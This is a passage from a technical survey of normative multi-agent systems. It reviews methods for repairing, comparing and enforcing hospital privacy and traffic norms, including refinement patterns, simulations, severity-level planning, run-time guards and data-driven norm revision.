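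Kafalı and colleagues nonetheless show R-Share as met with this mechanism in place. Their diagram merges the two solutions into one sequence, so it includes both the mechanism and the three weaker bans. The bans would allow the physician to inform the family, but the software would prevent it. A program that compares only norms would not detect this clash. The printed NuSMV code leaves out the mechanism, so it does not show whether R-Share is met with the mechanism in place.

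If someone added the mechanism to the code, NuSMV might still report R-Share as met, but for a reason that wouldn't help patients. The translation uses the patient's consent at one step to decide whether physicians can share data at the next. If a patient has consented and an emergency then cancels that consent, the model still allows the physician to inform the family at the step when the emergency begins, and one such path satisfies the formula. A staff physician could use the same gap to disclose the data to a third party, and Solution 2 has no norm against that.

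The hospital could fix the repair by splitting the mechanism in the same way as the ban:

m(¬consent, {}, {share_PHI_thirdparty})

m(¬consent ∧ ¬emergency, {}, {share_PHI_outside_physician, share_PHI_family})

Even then, the hospital should keep a norm against disclosure by its own staff. The mechanism could be a plugin that stops physicians from copying or downloading what is on their screens, but it would not stop them from talking, and a staff physician who gossips about a patient under Solution 2 breaks no rule. Mechanize is also supposed to add a ban on tampering with the new software, but the hospital repair leaves that out.

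Solution 2 also does not stop confidential communications in an emergency. Blocker changes how a request affects consent, but patients are still authorised to make requests at any time, which is why Solution 1 changed the authorisation. The specification that Kafalı and colleagues present as correct combines Solution 1 with the Blocker step but leaves out the mechanism that prevents sharing.

### Testing the patterns on students

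To test whether the patterns help designers, Kafalı and colleagues ran a study with 32 computer science graduate students, selected from 68 volunteers and paid $20 each. All of them received a tutorial on norms and a basic definition of refinement, and half also received a guide to the patterns. The students worked with pen and paper on three scenarios, two about hospitals and one about access to rooms and equipment in a university building.

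In one task, the students had to rewrite an analyst's norms to match what a hospital wanted. The norms prohibited physicians from publishing a patient's data or sharing it with colleagues, but authorised them to share it with families at any time. The hospital wanted physicians to be able to consult colleagues, and to inform families only in an emergency.

Two of the researchers wrote reference solutions and marked the students' work against them. Coverage is the share of the reference norms that a student wrote down, and correctness is the share of the student's norms that appear in the reference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the patterns have no effect. Kafalı and colleagues count a result as significant if p is below 0.05.

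| Students | Measure | With patterns | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Coverage | 65% | 62% | 0.66 |
| | Correctness | 67% | 62% | 0.55 |
| No knowledge of norms | Coverage | 75% | 61% | 0.15 |
| | Correctness | 78% | 58% | 0.03 |
| No industry experience in modelling | Coverage | 76% | 56% | 0.09 |
| | Correctness | 79% | 57% | 0.048 |

Overall, the patterns made no significant difference. Students who used them took 63 minutes, against 58 for those who didn't, but this difference was not significant either. They spent longer in the learning phase, 31 minutes against 24, but were about two minutes faster in the two later phases together.

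Kafalı and colleagues conclude that the patterns help inexperienced designers. The gains in correctness are large, around 20 percentage points, but the evidence for them is weak. The published figures suggest that each comparison involved only five or six students per group. The researchers also made fifteen comparisons across the three sets of students, including those of the time taken for each phase, without adjusting the significance threshold. Neither gain in correctness would remain significant after a standard correction for fifteen tests.

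If the patterns help beginners this much but barely change the overall average, they cannot have helped the other students. If six students in each group of sixteen knew nothing about norms, the other ten averaged about 60% correctness with the patterns and 64% without. That difference is too small to show that the patterns do harm, but it gives experienced designers little reason to learn them.

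The marking scheme also limits the study. A scenario can have several good repairs, as the hospital one does, but students lost marks if their repair worked and differed from the reference. Kafalı and colleagues could have used their own model checker to test whether each student's norms met the requirements, which is what the patterns are meant to achieve.

Students who used the patterns rated their helpfulness at 4.4 out of 5. They gave 4.27 to the idea that a tool listing all the possible changes would have helped.

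### Refinement as a search

Such a tool would have to search through possible changes. Kafalı and colleagues describe the task as a planning problem, a type of problem long studied in AI. Each state of the search is a whole specification, ⟨A, M, N⟩, and each move applies a pattern. The repair is the sequence of moves that leads from a specification that fails some requirement to one that, according to the model checker, meets them all.

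Suppose the hospital authorises physicians to open a record if the patient has consented and the physician has logged in:

a(physician, hospital, consent ∧ logged_in, EHR)

The program can use Grant to strengthen this authorisation by dropping *consent* or *logged_in*, adding an alternative condition such as *emergency*, or adding another act such as *operate*. If the specification uses 20 different statements, there are 36 ways to apply Grant alone to this one norm. If each step offered 100 changes in all, there would be a million sequences of three steps, and the program would have to run the model checker after each step. Kafalı and colleagues therefore suggest considering only statements relevant to the failed requirement.

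They also suggest preferring repairs that change little, judged either by how few pattern applications they need or by how close the new specification is to the old one. They cite studies in which costly changes and major reorganisations slowed the adoption of new technology.

A small change is not necessarily a good one, though. In the hospital, a program could replace the blanket ban with just one of the three weaker bans:

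p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, share_PHI_thirdparty)

It could then apply Limitation and Revoke as before. This repair meets the three requirements just as well as Solution 1 and leaves the hospital with fewer norms. But physicians could now inform families without consent on ordinary days too. The program would have no reason to reject the repair, because none of the three requirements protects patients' privacy from their families. The hospital would have to add a fourth:

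AG ¬(¬emergency ∧ ¬consent ∧ share_PHI_family)

A person who rewrites the norms by hand will probably preserve such protections without being told to, as Kafalı and colleagues did in Solution 1, but a program preserves only what somebody has listed. So before a hospital automates the search, it has to write down what works in its current rules as well as what doesn't.

### Tools that suggest repairs

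*Desen* describes the search but does not implement it. *Revani* included a tool that suggests revisions using an earlier, smaller set of patterns. The tool starts from norms that reflect common practice in emergency medicine before the 2003 revision of the HIPAA Privacy Rule. These norms forbid physicians to share or disclose patient data and let them open records only with consent. They fail three of four requirements, because physicians also need access to records, must log out after using them, and must be able to inform families in a disaster.

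The tool repairs the specification in three steps. It strengthens the authorisation so that physicians can also open records through the emergency department's computer, adds a commitment to log out afterwards, and then merges two prohibitions into a weaker one that forbids only disclosure to outsiders.

Kafalı and colleagues call the process sound, because any revision the tool suggests for a requirement meets that requirement, but not complete, because the tool may find no revision even when one exists. Soundness applies to only one requirement at a time, so a revision that meets R-Share can still break R-Disclose, as the first step of Solution 1 did.

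*Revani* can also include paths on which agents violate norms. If a physician opens a record and never logs out, the model checker finds a path on which the logout requirement fails. By allowing violations of one norm at a time, a hospital could learn which requirements depend on that norm. It could then see where one careless physician could do the most damage, and where it needs an overseer or a technical control.

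The researchers' laboratory, the Multiagent Systems and Service-Oriented Computing Laboratory, later described *WickeD*, an interface that lets people choose whether to apply each suggested pattern. Users enter their requirements and norms, and the program runs NuSMV and displays a result for each requirement. It suggests a pattern for each requirement that fails and updates the results if the users apply it. This should help with missing requirements, because a hospital administrator can reject a suggestion that removes a protection nobody thought to list.

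Recent tools for SLEEC rules, which govern robots and care systems, are better at finding faults than at repairing them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that finds conflicts that arise only in particular situations. In one example, two of a care robot's rules clash if a smoke alarm is sounding and the robot finds a person on the floor who does not agree to a call for help.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the tool to a system that tracks patients' vital signs. A patient changes the terms of consent while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new terms require the system to stop, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the system gets stuck. The tool identifies which two rules clash and in what situation. The designers still have to decide whether consent or monitoring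 should prevail.

Calinescu and colleagues mention another tool that uses a language model to help designers resolve such problems. The model might well produce repairs outside any fixed list of patterns. Each repair would need the same formal check as any other change, because it could sound sensible and still break another rule.

Calinescu and colleagues also hold that a compliant agent is not feasible if designers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities. That conclusion would be hasty if the search were as incomplete as *Revani*'s, since the tool might have missed a good repair.

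## Cost and risk of norms and technical controls

Several repairs may meet the same requirements, so a hospital also needs a way to choose among them. It could forbid physicians to publish patient data, for example, or install software that blocks the uploads. Kafalı and colleagues compare such options by cost and risk.

### Two rules of thumb

*Desen* offers two heuristics:

- **Cost.** Implementing a mechanism costs more than enforcing a norm.
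- **Risk.** The violation of a norm carries a higher risk than the malfunction of a mechanism.

By these rules, a repair that changes only norms costs less but carries more risk than one that relies on software. The rules can be applied without numerical estimates, so they are useful early in a design, before any are available.

The cost rule compares the mostly one-time cost of a plugin with the continuing cost of a norm, since a hospital has to read logs and investigate complaints for as long as the norm is in force. If staff override access rules as often as in the Norwegian studies, reviewing the logs could cost more than the plugin.

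The risk rule leaves out more. Risk usually combines the chance of a failure with the harm it causes, and this rule includes neither. It also ignores which act the norm or mechanism controls, although a jammed lock on the allergy records could lead to a patient's death, while one on the billing records would only delay an invoice. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that their rules ignore the act, and suggest using an ontology to attach a cost and a risk to each statement in the specification.

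### A simulated hospital

Kafalı and colleagues also built a simulation that shows what happens when norms and mechanisms fail. It has 100 residents and one hospital, and it runs in steps. At each step, a resident may fall ill, and an ill resident's health declines until a physician treats them. A physician can treat either one critical patient in three steps or three less serious ones in one step. If the family knows about a critical illness, the patient has a 25% chance of recovering a step early.

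During an outbreak, everyone who falls ill becomes critically ill. If the residents' average health drops below 75 out of 100, the community declares an emergency and the hospital brings in outside physicians. It releases them when average health rises above 85.

The researchers varied these parameters:

| Parameter | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own physicians | 15 | 25 |
| Outside physicians | 5 | 15 |
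| Chance that a resident falls ill, per step | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance of an outbreak, per step | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compliance of outside physicians with norms | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Availability of mechanisms | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The eight settings combine high or low staffing, disease and reliability. The two staffing levels were set high or low together, as were illness and outbreaks. "Reliability" meant the availability of mechanisms in the design that used only mechanisms, and the compliance of outside physicians in all the others. The hospital's own physicians always had a compliance of 0.90.

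The five designs differ in how they treat three acts:

| Design | Publishing data online | Sharing data with other physicians | Informing the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | ban | ban on sharing with outsiders, except in an emergency | authorisation in an emergency |
| Mechanisms only | software block | software opens access for outsiders in an emergency | software allows it in an emergency |
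| Mixed | software block | ban on sharing with outsiders, except in an emergency | authorisation in an emergency |
| Pattern group | ban | authorisation to share with colleagues | duty in an emergency, ban at other times |
| Control group | ban | authorisation to share with colleagues | authorisation in an emergency, ban at other times |

The researchers wrote the first three designs themselves. They assembled the other two from the best answers in their student study, using four students who had the refinement patterns and three who did not.

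They ran each design three times in each setting, for 10,000 steps a run. These are the averages over all eight settings:

| Design | Unauthorised disclosures | Residents alive | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 0.97 | 56.91 | 44.97 |
| Mechanisms only | none | 34.48 | 28.11 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 59.15 | 46.65 |
| Pattern group | 0.95 | 61.71 | 48.75 |
| Control group | 0.97 | 57.63 | 45.55 |

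The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the last two columns. The labels above come from the main text and are more plausible, because average health cannot exceed the number of residents alive out of 100 if the dead count as having zero health. The designs rank in the same order either way.

### How much the differences mean

The designs differed significantly on all three measures in an overall test (p = 0.025 for disclosure, 0.019 for survival and 0.03 for health). The researchers then compared the designs in pairs, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. The mixed design had significantly fewer disclosures than the norms-only and control-group designs. Its advantage over the pattern group's design was not significant after the correction, and no pair of designs differed significantly in survival or health.

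That includes the gap of 22 residents between the norms-only and mechanism-only designs. Yet the mechanism-only design came last for survival in all eight settings. If all five designs were equally good, the same design would come last in all eight only about once in 78,000 attempts. The published statistics fit a test with eight values per design, one for each setting. The test apparently did not compare designs within the same setting, so the large variation in survival between settings could have hidden even a large difference between designs. The mechanism-only design therefore probably does perform worse in this model.

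The lead of the pattern group's design is much less secure. Each of the four designs that use norms kept the most residents alive in at least one setting, so their ranking depends heavily on the circumstances. Kafalı and colleagues attribute the lead to the duty to inform families in an emergency, which has physicians contact the family unprompted, whereas under the other designs they wait for the family to ask. Contacting the family unprompted gives more patients a chance of early recovery.

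The pattern group's design also contains a norm conflict, which the table of designs leaves out:

a(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_family)

p(physician, hospital, ¬emergency, share_PHI_family)

Outside an emergency, the hospital both authorises physicians to inform the family and forbids them to do so. An overlap test would detect this conflict. The design still scored well in the simulation, so a hospital should check a specification for conflicts before trusting such scores.

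All four designs with norms kept more residents alive in the settings with more disease, which casts some doubt on the model. Under the norms-only design, an average of 68 residents were alive in the four settings with frequent illness and outbreaks, compared with 46 in the other four. Perhaps the additional illness triggered emergencies that brought in more staff, but the paper does not discuss this. Kafalı and colleagues say that they meant to compare designs rather than model real health care, so the survival figures should not be read as predictions for a hospital.

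### The harm behind the word "risk"

The risk rule holds for disclosure in the simulation. The mechanism-only design had no disclosures, even when its mechanisms were available only 70% of the time. The mixed design, which used software to block online publication, had about a fifth as many disclosures as the norms-only design.

For treatment, the rule fails. Kafalı and colleagues explain the low survival under the mechanism-only design by mechanisms that were unavailable when a physician was treating a critically ill patient. A physician who violates a privacy norm still treats the patient, but one who cannot get access may have to stop. The damage occurred almost entirely where critical illness was common:

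| Average number of residents alive | Rare illness and outbreaks | Frequent illness and outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 46.2 | 67.6 |
| Mechanisms only | 43.4 | 25.6 |

Both results occur because the simulated mechanisms *fail closed*. When the software stops working, it blocks the act it controls, which protects the patients' data but endangers the patients. A mechanism that *fails open* would let everyone in when it broke, with the opposite effects. "The risk of a malfunction" is therefore ambiguous until a designer specifies the harm and how the mechanism fails.

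The mixed design works well because it leaves access during treatment to norms and uses software only to control publishing data online, which no patient's treatment depends on. If the software fails closed, a physician cannot upload a record, but nobody's health suffers.

### An illustrative calculation

Kafalı and colleagues suggest that further simulations could show how high a fault rate a hospital can tolerate in its mechanisms. An expected-loss calculation gives a simple version of this limit by multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by the size of the loss and adding the results. The figures in the following example are invented.

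Suppose a hospital expects 1,000 emergency patients and has two ways to protect their records. It can open the records to every physician on duty and forbid improper disclosure. Or it can install a lock that opens a record only to the physician treating that patient, and that fails closed. Assume that:

- under the norm, physicians improperly disclose the data of 5% of patients;
- the lock prevents all such disclosures;
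- a patient whose record stays closed has an additional 0.5% chance of dying;
- each disclosure counts as a loss of 20 units, and each death as a loss of 10,000.

The norm leads to 50 disclosures, an expected loss of 50 × 20 = 1,000 units. The loss from the lock depends on how often it works:

| Availability of the lock | Records that stay closed | Expected additional deaths | Expected loss | Better choice |
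|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.005 | 50 | lock |
| 99% | 10 | 0.05 | 500 | lock |
| 98% | 20 | 0.1 | 1,000 | equal |
| 90% | 100 | 0.5 | 5,000 | norm |
| 70% | 300 | 1.5 | 15,000 | norm |

So the lock is better if it is available more than 98% of the time, and the norm is better if it is not. In general, let q be the availability of the lock, p the chance of a disclosure under the norm, D the loss from a disclosure and B the expected loss from a blocked record. The lock is better if

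(1 − q) × B < p × D

Here B is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 and p × D is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which gives the threshold of 98%.

The cost rule also affects the threshold. If the lock costs the equivalent of 600 units more than enforcing the norm, it must be available at least 99.2% of the time to be worth installing. B is close to zero for blocking online publication, so even an unreliable block could be worthwhile if it is cheap.

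The simulation shows no such reversal. The mechanism-only design kept an average of 35.4 residents alive at an availability of 0.90 and 33.6 at 0.70, and it ranked last at both levels. This does not show that availability is unimportant, because both levels are far below the threshold in the example and may be in the simulation too. Testing this would require running the simulation with much more reliable mechanisms.

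The lock would look even better if it failed open, because the hospital would then rely on the norm only during failures. Its expected loss would be (1 − q) × 1,000, which is below 1,000 whenever the lock works at all. But an intruder would then have a reason to break the lock. Letting physicians override the lock is a compromise, provided the override still works when the rest of the software is down.

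### Why one scale may mislead

The calculation treats 500 disclosures as being as bad as one death. If the lock is available 98% of the time, the hospital is indifferent between 50 disclosures and a one-in-ten chance that an additional patient dies. Many people would reject any such equivalence, however carefully someone chose the numbers.

Gasparini and colleagues object to putting all violations on one additive scale. Computer models often represent the severity of a violation as a fine or other loss of utility, so enough minor violations can outweigh a grave one. They call this an additive fallacy, after a 1988 paper by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. They point out that the law sorts offences into kinds, such as misdemeanours and felonies in the United States. Security services similarly classify documents by level, on the idea that revealing one document at a higher level is worse than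 revealing any number at a lower one.

The analogy with documents is not entirely convincing, because enough restricted documents might together reveal a secret. The argument is stronger for the hospital, where it would be odd to justify leaving a patient untreated by saying that this prevented 501 disclosures.

### Planning with severity levels

Gasparini and colleagues therefore ask designers only to state which violations are more severe than which others. The order can be partial, so a designer may leave some pairs unranked. The method then uses this order to compare whole outcomes. Outcome A is better than outcome B if two conditions hold:

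1. B violates at least one norm that A does not.
2. Every norm that only A violates is less severe than some norm that only B violates.

Suppose the hospital considers it worse to leave a critical patient untreated than to disclose data or fail to report a disclosure. In outcome A, a physician treats the patient but discloses the data and files no report. In outcome B, the physician leaves the patient untreated and discloses nothing. A is better, although it violates two norms and B violates only one.

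Gasparini and colleagues prove that this comparison has no cycles, so a program can rank every outcome. Rank 1 is the most compliant, and higher numbers are worse.

An agent that plans ahead also has to compare sequences of outcomes, and here the additive fallacy can return. The paper gives an example with three sequences. Adding up the ranks, and treating the total as a penalty, produces the opposite order from comparing severity levels:

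| Sequence | Ranks of its three states | Total penalty | Order by total | Order by severity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | best | worst |
| h₂ | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | middle | middle |
| h₃ | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | worst | best |

If rank 6 stands for an untreated critical patient, the sequence with the best total is the only one in which that happens. A comparison by severity level counts the states at the worst rank first. Only h₁ has a state of rank 6, so it is the worst sequence. Neither of the others has a state of rank 5, so the program compares them at rank 4, where h₂ has two states and h₃ has one, which makes h₃ the best. This comparison is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same.

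To use this comparison in calculations, Gasparini and colleagues give each state a penalty expressed as a power of ε, a positive quantity smaller than any positive real number. In the example, states of rank 6, 4 and 3 have penalties of ε⁰ = 1, ε² and ε³, respectively. No finite number of ε² penalties adds up to 1, so no number of lesser violations can outweigh the worst one.

The planner then looks for a strategy for each agent, given that each agent sees only part of the situation and its actions may fail. It first minimizes the expected number of states at the worst level, then does the same for each less severe level in turn, without increasing the number at any more severe level. An agent may therefore commit a minor violation, even when it could comply with every norm at that moment, to reduce the chance of a more serious one later. For instance, a surgeon might break the rule to log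 out after each use of a computer if an emergency patient is about to arrive.

### What severity levels cost

Planning for a team with only partial information is NEXP-complete even with ordinary penalties, which means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Severity levels do not make the problem easier, so Gasparini and colleagues use an approximate method that does not guarantee how close its plans come to the best ones.

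They tested it on their harbour scenario, with plans covering 20 time steps. In the largest case, with three agents and three vessels, the basic version took an average of 7,609 seconds (more than two hours). Two improvements reduced this to 3,236 seconds (about 54 minutes) without a significant loss in plan quality. One stops optimising the less severe levels early, and the other concentrates on situations likely to lead to severe violations. The plans were far better than random ones, but they had no optimal plans to compare them with.

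The basic version needed only 32 seconds with two agents instead of three. If the time keeps growing at a similar rate, a hospital could not use this planner for thirty physicians. It could still use the severity levels to compare a few plans that people drew up.

The levels also have a drawback that faster computers would not remove. In the example of the lock, suppose the hospital considers an untreated patient worse than any number of disclosures. It should then choose the norm unless the lock is perfectly available. Even if only one record in a million stayed closed, the lock would be expected to cause five additional deaths per billion patients, while the norm would be expected to cause none. The hospital would have to accept ten million disclosures to avoid one expected death. A strict order of levels avoids the additive scale's problem of letting minor harms outweigh grave ones too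 easily, but it gives minor harms no weight against even the smallest chance of a grave one.

A hospital also cannot use this notation to say that two lesser violations together are worse than a more serious one. If leaving a patient untreated is more severe than either disclosing data or falsifying a record, it is automatically more severe than doing both. Gasparini and colleagues suggest ranking sets of violations instead, but leave open how to do this without creating circular preferences.

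They also admit that timing can distort the results. Suppose two physicians each break a different norm, and neither norm is more severe than the other. If both violations occur at the same step, that state ranks worse than a state with only one of them. The planner therefore prefers to have the two violations on different days. This could make sense if simultaneous violations do more damage, but often they do not.

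A reasonable compromise would be to keep levels for harms that the hospital refuses to trade off, and to ignore differences in probability below a cut-off. Someone would have to choose that cut-off, which brings back part of the judgement that the levels were meant to remove.

### Norms that no guard can enforce

So far, the calculation has assumed that a lock does exactly what the hospital wants whenever it is working. For some norms, this is impossible. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study *guards*, which are functions that look at what has happened so far and disable some of the possible next steps. A good guard should meet three conditions:

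1. Every course of events that it still allows complies with the norm.
2. It does not rule out any course of events that complies.
3. It always leaves at least one possible next step, so the system never gets stuck.

A guard that meets all three *perfectly enforces* the norm. One that meets only the first and third enforces it, but may block behaviour that the norm allows.

Guards work well for safety norms, which forbid something from ever happening, but they may have to look several steps ahead. Suppose a hospital must never let a certain company hold its patients' data. If a physician sends a record to an outside clinic, the clinic's system copies it overnight, and the copy then goes automatically to that company. A guard that checks only the next step allows the physician to send the record, because the clinic is not the company. By the time it detects the problem, it can no longer prevent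 the violation. A guard that looks three steps ahead stops the physician from sending the record.

Alechina and colleagues prove that guards can perfectly enforce every safety norm of the kind they consider, given enough lookahead. But a guard may have to look ahead about as far as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. For simpler safety norms, a program can list in advance all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, and the guard then only checks whether the next state is on the list. The time to prepare this list grows moderately with the number of states, which can be very large.

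Liveness norms, which require something to happen eventually, are different. Take the norm "the surgeon eventually operates", with no deadline. At each step, the surgeon can either wait or operate, and only waiting forever violates the norm. A guard then has two options:

- If it always allows the surgeon to wait, the surgeon can wait forever and violate the norm.
- If it forbids waiting after, say, ten steps, it rules out operating after eleven, which the norm allows.

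No guard can therefore enforce this norm perfectly. A guard can enforce it only by also blocking some compliant behaviour, in effect imposing a deadline that the hospital never set. Alechina and colleagues show that such imperfect enforcement is possible for the liveness norms they consider, if the system allows compliance at all.

A hospital can solve part of the problem by stating the deadline, which turns the duty into a safety norm. In theory, a guard could then enforce the norm perfectly by leaving surgery as the only option at the last possible moment. That might work for a surgical robot. Software can lock doors and screens, but it cannot make a human surgeon operate. For duties that people must perform, the hospital still needs a norm and someone accountable for it.

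Some norms cannot be enforced by any guard on a particular system. For example, if the hospital may begin a night shift with no surgeon on duty, disabling other actions will not make an operation happen. Nor can a guard help once events have made a violation unavoidable.

Guards cannot resolve norm conflicts either. If the patient is unconscious, a guard cannot enforce both the duty to operate in an emergency and the ban on operating without consent. It must either let one norm be violated or leave the system with no possible next step. The hospital has to decide which norm takes priority before it can hand enforcement over to software.

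## Revising norms from observed behaviour and by negotiation

The methods so far take little account of how people will react to a new norm. For instance, *Desen*'s model checker assumes that everyone complies, and a guard forces them to comply. Designers often cannot predict the reaction, and may discover only after a norm takes effect that the system still misses its goal even though people obey the norm.

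### When obedience defeats the goal

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example from traffic. Cars on a 10-kilometre road must not exceed 15 km/h, and the fine for speeding is €10,000. The designer's goal is that no car spends more than 35 minutes on the road. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so it cannot meet the goal.

They suggest four ways to loosen the norm, with these effects on the goal:

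| What changes | New version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | the limit applies only in heavy traffic | obedient cars can meet the goal, except in heavy traffic |
| Prohibited act | the limit rises to 20 km/h | an obedient car can finish in 30 minutes |
| Deadline | the limit ends halfway | an obedient car can finish in time if it averages at least 20 km/h afterwards |
| Sanction | the fine falls to €5 | only cars that break the limit can meet the goal |

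In the paper's terms, only the first three changes relax the norm, because they reduce the set of behaviours that violate it. The lower fine does not change that set, but encourages drivers to break the limit. Since the goal covers every car, the lower fine would succeed only if every driver broke the limit. The HIPAA waiver similarly removes a penalty and leaves the duty in place. But a hospital that wants its staff to break a rule would do better to change the rule, because otherwise its most conscientious physicians will keep obeying it.

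A hospital could have a norm like the speed limit. Suppose it forbids physicians to open a new patient's record until a clerk has confirmed the patient's identity. The rule prevents mix-ups on ordinary days. But in a disaster, many patients arrive without papers, the clerk needs 40 minutes for each, and physicians who obey the rule treat critical patients too late.

### Searching records of behaviour for a better norm

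Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, revise norms by using traces, which here are finite records of what individual agents did. Their method covers prohibitions of the form

(φC, φP, φD)

The prohibition comes into force when φC is true, forbids φP, and lapses when φD becomes true. A trace violates it if φC is true at some step and φP at the same or a later step, and φD is not true at either step or in between. The hospital's rule about identity is:

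(admitted, open_record, identity_confirmed)

Someone outside the program labels each trace good or bad, depending on whether it served the system's goal, so the program does not need to know the goal. This helps when the goal is something a norm cannot sensibly require. For example, "Do not collide" is a poor traffic norm because a collision also depends on other drivers and the weather.

Suppose the hospital has four traces:

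| Patient | Events after admission | Label | Original norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | identity confirmed, then record opened | good | allows | allows |
| critical | record opened, then identity confirmed | good: treated in time | forbids | allows |
| stable | record opened, then identity confirmed | bad: wrong record opened | forbids | forbids |
| critical | identity confirmed, then record opened | bad: treated too late | allows | allows |

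An ideal norm would allow every good trace and forbid every bad one. Dell’Anna and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete. They therefore look for a norm that is merely better than the current one, in two steps:

1. **Generate candidates.** The program makes the condition, the prohibited state or the deadline broader or narrower, using statements that it finds in the traces. To weaken the hospital's norm, it can look at the states that put the norm in force in the two traces that violate it. One of these patients was critical and the other stable, so the program tries the conditions admitted ∧ critical and admitted ∧ stable.
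2. **Select the most accurate candidate.** Accuracy is the number of good traces that the norm allows plus the number of bad traces that it forbids, divided by the number of all traces. The original norm scores 50%, the version for critical patients 25%, and the version for stable patients 75%.

The program therefore chooses (admitted ∧ stable, open_record, identity_confirmed), which lets physicians open a critical patient's record at once.

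The number of possible combinations doubles with every statement that the program may use. To keep the search manageable, the researchers limited their experiments to eight statements of each kind and at most 1,024 combinations. These limits make the running time polynomial, but the program may miss a better norm.

### How well the revised norms performed

The experiments used a traffic simulator with a 10-kilometre stretch of motorway. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 cars and trucks drove under a randomly chosen speed norm. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed it, and the others ignored it. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second.

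| Norm | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| Weakened | 56% |
| Strengthened | 75% |
| Altered in any direction | 78% |

The original norms were a weak baseline. On average, 52.5% of the journeys were good, so a norm that forbade nothing would have been almost as accurate as they were. Choosing at random among the altered candidates gave an accuracy of only 51%, which shows that most of the improvement comes from the selection step.

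The altered norms also scored 78% on journeys that the researchers had held back from the search, but those journeys came from the same simulations, with the same norm in force. On journeys from a simulation with no norm, the altered norms scored 59% and the originals 50%. The second test matters more for an emergency, because people are then unlikely to behave as they did when the hospital collected its data.

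A norm can also be bad even when its accuracy is high. In at least one simulation, accuracy rose by 88 percentage points, but the published figures imply that the revised norm forbade at least about 70% of journeys. If nearly every journey goes badly, a program can score well by forbidding nearly all of them, but that doesn't tell drivers how to make a good journey.

With two norms, one on speed and one on the distance between vehicles, the program can revise each separately or look for the best pair. These are the average results per 1,500 journeys:

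| Norms | Good journeys that at least one norm forbids | Bad journeys that both norms allow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 688 |
| Revised separately | 92 | 207 |
| Revised together | 38 | 355 |

Revising norms separately lets fewer bad journeys through than revising them together, but it also blocks more good ones. A hospital that cared most about getting patients treated would therefore prefer to revise its norms together, while one that cared most about preventing disclosures might revise them separately.

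### A good fit to the wrong behaviour

Accuracy measures how well a norm sorts past behaviour, not what people will do once the norm changes. In the hospital example, the revised norm still misclassifies the last trace because it allows a physician to wait for the clerk. This error may not matter much, since most physicians will stop waiting once the rule no longer requires it.

The same weakness can make the program change a norm in the wrong direction. If every car on the 10-kilometre road obeys the 15 km/h limit, every trace complies with the norm but is bad. These traces are evidence only that the norm allows too much, so the program can only propose stricter norms, although the designer should relax the limit. Dell’Anna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also collecting data under other norms, or under none.

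People who break the norm can supply the missing evidence. If some drivers ignore the limit and arrive in time, their good traces violate the norm, and the program can learn to relax it. Hospitals can collect similar evidence only if their software allows overrides. A log in which physicians repeatedly opened critical patients' records early, with good results, would support an exception.

The labels create a further difficulty because some outcomes, such as traffic jams, depend on many people's journeys. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that their method could still cope if identical traces received different labels. If a truck's behaviour coincided with a jam once in ten journeys, a norm against that behaviour would be right once and wrong nine times, so the program would probably reject it. They leave the experiments for later work.

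### Revising the sanction

In earlier work from 2020, Dell'Anna and colleagues kept the norms and revised only the sanctions. Their method requires estimating the agents' preferences, including how much each type of agent would pay to break a norm. If no driver would pay more than €2 to speed, a fine of €3 stops all speeding. But full compliance is not always desirable, as the 15 km/h limit shows, so the program also has to learn how compliance affects the goals.

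It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The network estimates how likely the system is to meet its goals in each situation when agents obey or break each norm. Six strategies use these estimates to decide how the number of violations should change:

- **Naive synergy** considers each norm separately and asks whether the goals are more likely to be met when agents obey it or break it.
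- **Combined synergy** looks for the best combination of norms to have obeyed and broken.
- **Naive sensitivity analysis** estimates how far violations of one norm must rise or fall, assuming that violations of the others stay the same.
- **n-CPT sensitivity analysis** makes this estimate for all the norms together.
- **Synergy+MLE** adds to combined synergy an estimate of which norms agents were probably obeying or breaking when the goals failed.
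- **The state-based strategy** also considers the overall level of obedience, and revises only some kinds of norm at each step.

The program then looks for sanctions that should produce the suggested change, applies them and observes the result.

The researchers tested the strategies on a simulated ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The goals were short journeys and few stationary cars. Each of the 12 experiments had 256 possible settings of the sanctions, of which between 3 and 96 were acceptable. The n-CPT strategy did best overall, needing about six revisions on average. In the hardest experiment, where only three settings were acceptable, it averaged about 12 revisions, while the others averaged between 20 and 52.

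The researchers also compared these results with random search, but greatly overstated how long it takes. They assumed that it would try as many settings as there are unacceptable ones, which is 98.8% of all settings in the hardest experiment and 62.5% in the easiest. On average, a random search without repetition would need about 63 revisions in the hardest experiment, or a quarter of the settings, and fewer than two in the easiest. The n-CPT strategy is therefore still a clear improvement when acceptable settings are rare, but random search works about as well when they make up more than a third of the total.

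The assumption about preferences is hard to satisfy in hospitals. A fine that deters a physician from gossiping on an ordinary day may not deter one who believes a patient will die without a phone call to the family. The method could be extended to preferences that vary between situations, but someone would have to estimate those preferences for emergencies too.

### Learning from examples or from accidents

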